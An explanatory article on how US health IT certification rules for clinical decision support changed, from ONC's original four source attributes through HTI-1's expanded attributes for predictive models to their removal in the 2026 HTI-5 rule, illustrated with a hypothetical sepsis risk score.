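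The attributes also omit the population the advice is based on. HbA1c results can be misleading in people with certain blood disorders, such as sickle cell disease, but a doctor would have to know this already or find it in the cited guideline. ONC said in 2012 that its goal was "not to assess the quality or evidence basis of decision support" but to let providers do so. Its original claim that users could "fully evaluate" an intervention with this information was still too strong, because the attributes mostly show them where to start looking.

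The 2015 source attributes also left out information that could reveal bias, as an example in ONC's 2023 proposal shows. Some software recommends a first drug for high blood pressure based on a national guideline that treats Black patients differently from others. Under the 2015 criterion, a doctor could look up the guideline's citation but would not necessarily learn that the software had used the patient's race. ONC proposed making the use of such data a separate source attribute, and added it to the list along with many others in 2024.

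## How HTI-1 replaced the criterion and what HTI-5 removes

ONC designed the four source attributes for advice that people had drawn from research or a guideline. By the early 2020s many record systems also contained predictive models, which derive their rules from the records of past patients. In April 2023 ONC proposed to revise the criterion, which had changed little since 2012. It argued that certification needed new requirements because decision support software had evolved, especially through machine learning.

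In its 2024 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1), ONC also gave health equity as a reason for the change. It wanted users to know whether a tool used data such as a patient's race, and whether anyone had tested a predictive model for fairness. It tied the new criterion to two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI.

ONC also expected large savings, reasoning that hospitals would choose more accurate models if they could compare them. It estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone.

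### A sepsis score under the old attributes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Suppose a hospital's record system uses a model to score each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100, based on vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the score passes 60. The developer trained the model on past patients at three large teaching hospitals.

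From the four old attributes, the nurse could learn that the maker of the record system built the score at its own expense, released it in 2021 and revised it in 2023. The citation, if there was one, might lead to an article about the model. The nurse could not learn from the attributes whether a score of 60 means a 60 percent chance of sepsis, how many cases the model misses, how many of its alerts are false, or whether anyone had tested it outside the three teaching hospitals. A small rural hospital would particularly want to know about that testing.

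A doctor could check the HbA1c reminder by comparing its rule with the cited guideline. The sepsis score has no such guideline, and its rule is a set of numerical weights calculated from the training data, so a user has to judge it by that data and by its results. It is unclear whether the old attributes even applied to such a score, because paragraph (v) required them for "evidence-based" interventions and a developer could have argued that a model was not one.

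### The two criteria side by side

The new criterion, § 170.315(b)(11), covers decision support interventions (DSIs) of two kinds, evidence-based and predictive.

| Part | § 170.315(a)(9) | § 170.315(b)(11) under HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | While a user is interacting with the software | Same |
| Settings by user role | Yes | Same |
| Use of data from referral summaries | Medications, allergies, problems | Same |
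| Data for evidence-based advice | Six kinds | Eight kinds, adding procedures and implanted devices |
| Predictive models | No separate category | Any data in ONC's core data standard |
| Attributes for evidence-based advice | 4 | 13 |
| Attributes for predictive models | None specified | 31 |
| User feedback | Not required | Required for evidence-based advice |
| Risk management | Not required | Required for the developer's own predictive models |
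| Reference links through Infobutton | Required | Dropped |

The drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks stayed in a separate criterion, § 170.315(a)(4), which HTI-1 left unchanged, according to ONC's *Criteria Updates Quick Reference* (2024).

ONC defined a predictive DSI as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training or example data" and then produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation (quoted in HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). The method can be as simple as an equation. Large language models probably count too if a certified developer supplies them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI*.

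Evidence-based DSIs are limited to advice related to a patient's care that the software actively presents to users. This includes more than pop-ups. HIMSS explains that a guideline-based suggestion for when a patient should come back is covered, but a function that acts without the user's knowledge is not.

### From four attributes to 13 and 31

For evidence-based advice, ONC kept the four old attributes and added nine, which show whether the advice uses the patient's race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances (such as housing) or health status assessments. A doctor looking up the blood pressure advice from ONC's 2023 example could now see that it used race. ONC did not require an explanation of why the advice used race or what difference race made, so the doctor would still need the guideline.

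The 31 attributes for predictive models fall into nine groups, which AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* lists. For the sepsis score, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Details and output:** who developed and funded the score, and what the number means.
- **Purpose:** the patients and staff it is for, such as adults on general wards and their nurses, and whether it is meant to inform a decision or replace one.
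- **Cautioned uses:** known risks and settings to avoid, such as intensive care.
- **Development:** which patients the training data included and left out, and how well they match the patients the score is meant for.
- **Fairness:** what the developer did to find and reduce bias.
- **External validation:** who tested the score on data from elsewhere, and how.
- **Performance:** measures of accuracy and fairness, and any studies of whether the score improved patients' health.
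- **Maintenance:** how the developer or hospital checks that the score still works.
- **Updates:** how often the developer revises the model and corrects problems.

This is much closer to what the rural hospital needs, but ONC did not require developers to have done everything on the list. If nobody had tested the sepsis score on outside data, the software could show that the information was not available. ONC probably had little choice, since requiring outside tests would have meant setting standards for the models themselves. A hospital comparing two products could at least see that the information was missing and count that against the product.

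Hospital staff also had to be able to add and change attributes. The rural hospital could test the score on its own patients and record the result beside the developer's figures.

### Feedback and risk management

In 2015, ONC dropped its plan to have software log users' responses, but in HTI-1 it required software to let users give feedback on evidence-based advice. The software also had to let selected staff export the feedback along with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. These records could help a clinic notice a faulty rule, such as an HbA1c reminder that misses one laboratory's results.

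The feedback requirement did not cover predictive models. This omission is strange because a sepsis score's usefulness depends heavily on how many false alarms it causes on a particular ward. A hospital could still collect this information, but certified software was not required to support this.

For predictive models, ONC instead required the developer to manage risks. The developer had to analyse and reduce risks to qualities such as validity, reliability, fairness, safety and privacy, and have policies for how it acquired and used data. It also had to publish a summary of these practices. ONC set no minimum accuracy for the models, so a developer could follow all the required practices and still sell a sepsis score with mediocre accuracy.

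### Whose tools the developer had to document

The developer had to fill in the attributes only for tools it supplied as part of its product, including any models made by other companies. If a hospital connected a sepsis score that it had bought separately or built itself, the record system needed fields for the attributes, but the system's developer did not have to fill them in.

ONC had proposed a wider duty in 2023 that covered predictive tools a certified product enabled or connected to, whoever made them. Developers objected that they could not vouch for other companies' models. ONC accepted the objection and narrowed the duty in the final rule.

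The change was fair to developers, who often had no access to the details. But it meant that a hospital could get 31 facts about the sepsis score that came with its record system and none about a competing score from a company outside the certification programme. ONC could not regulate that company directly, and the hospital had to ask the company for the information.

### Other objections to HTI-1

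Some commenters worried that the attributes would expose trade secrets. ONC replied that it was asking for descriptions, not code or training data. The attributes also only had to be available to selected users of the product, whereas the risk management summary had to be public.

Others saw an overlap with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some software as medical devices. ONC answered that the two sets of rules complemented each other and that it had worked with the FDA to align them. Many decision support tools are not devices under FDA rules, so without HTI-1 their developers might not have had to document them for any federal agency.

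Many developers wanted more time. ONC gave them less than a year after publication, which was short for a rule that required new screens, documents and internal procedures.

### The changeover

Developers could keep products certified to § 170.315(a)(9) until 31 December 2024. From 1 January 2025, a record system needed certification to § 170.315(b)(11) to meet the Base EHR definition. Certification is voluntary for developers, but those serving providers in the federal programmes had little choice but to meet the deadline.

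Before the changeover, ONC also asked the bodies that certify software to pay specific attention to how products made the old attributes available to users, according to SLI Compliance's *ONC New*. The check applied to products already under surveillance, meaning review after certification. ONC had accepted developers' own declarations for this criterion since 2017, so for some products this may have been the first outside check of the attributes in years.

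### What ONC proposed in HTI-5

In December 2025, less than a year after the new requirements took effect, ONC proposed removing most of them. On his first day in office, President Trump had revoked both executive orders cited in HTI-1. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review actions taken under the AI order. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before the AI order, but said many of its aims had matched the order's.

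ONC argued on practical grounds that the attributes had not worked. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. ONC said it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one. It had also found no published research showing that the attributes helped hospitals evaluate AI, and concluded that the benefits it had predicted, including the sepsis savings, were not appearing.

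This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A hospital committee that reads the attributes on a screen and rejects a model leaves no public record, and HTI-1 did not require hospitals or developers to report how often anyone looked at the attributes. Hospitals also take time to choose and test software, so few could have published a study within a year. But ONC had justified the costs of HTI-1 with a forecast of billions of dollars in savings, so it was reasonable to ask for some evidence of them.

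Developers also complained that they had to document their models when technology companies outside the certification programme did not. ONC conceded that it lacked the legal power to treat similar products alike. The complaint is justified, but although removing the requirement makes treatment equal, it leaves hospitals with less information about certified products and no more about the others.

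ONC also proposed smaller changes to the criterion. Predictive tools would no longer have to work with every item in the core data standard, which includes unlikely inputs such as phone numbers. Software would not have to use data from referral summaries for decision support. The feedback function would stay.

### What the final rule removes

ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and a few amendments follow on 1 January 2027.

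The final HTI-5 rule is much narrower than the proposal. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists 34 criteria for removal and seven for revision. ONC removed 14 and revised seven, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It kept the privacy and security criteria and the baseline requirements for usability.

Most of the cuts to decision support remained. Pennic lists three paragraphs of § 170.315(b)(11) as removed: (iv), which contains the source attributes; (v), which gives users access to them; and (vi), which covers risk management. Developers also no longer have to keep reviewing and updating this material.

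Paragraph (iv) contains the 13 attributes for evidence-based advice as well as the 31 for predictive models, though news coverage has mostly presented the change as the end of AI "model cards" (standard descriptions of a model). ONC had proposed to remove "all requirements related to source attributes", arguing that clinicians did not use the information for either kind of tool. If the whole paragraph is removed, as Pennic reports, the four original attributes will be lost too. For the first time since the 2014 Edition, certified software would not have to show where the HbA1c reminder came from.

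ONC also proposed to delete the text of § 170.315(a)(9). It probably did so, because the final rule has a section on the old criterion and ONC lists the criterion as removed. The deletion makes no practical difference, since nobody has been able to certify a product to that criterion since the end of 2024.

### Who reads a model card

According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC gave three main reasons in the final rule for removing the requirements: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

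Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the removal opposed it. Some argued that the cards were for the people who choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software, and that clinicians at the bedside had never been the main readers. A committee could ask for the information before a model went live, and later compare the developer's claims with the model's results.

The commenters have the stronger argument. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide what to do about the patient and has no time to study the training data, while a purchasing committee has weeks to make a decision that affects every patient the model will score. HTI-1 also required access to the attributes only for "a limited set of identified users", so low use at the bedside did not show that the rule had failed. Their argument does not prove that committees used the cards, though.

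ONC's point about cost is harder to judge. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just decision support. By 2025, developers had already paid to build the screens and write the first descriptions. Removing the requirement won't recover that money, but it saves them the cost of updates and of documenting new models.

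The other regulators cover only part of the gap. Many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule to cover them. That rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The source attributes contained much of the information providers need to do this. The rule also does not address a sepsis score that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

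The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade group, welcomed several of the final rule's adjustments while still evaluating the details. Its members can keep the model cards they have already written, and some probably will if customers ask for them. But from 28 December certified developers will no longer have a federal duty to update the cards, and out-of-date cards could mislead a hospital.

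Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever a model changes. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small practice buying a standard product has less bargaining power and may have no one on staff who knows what to ask for.
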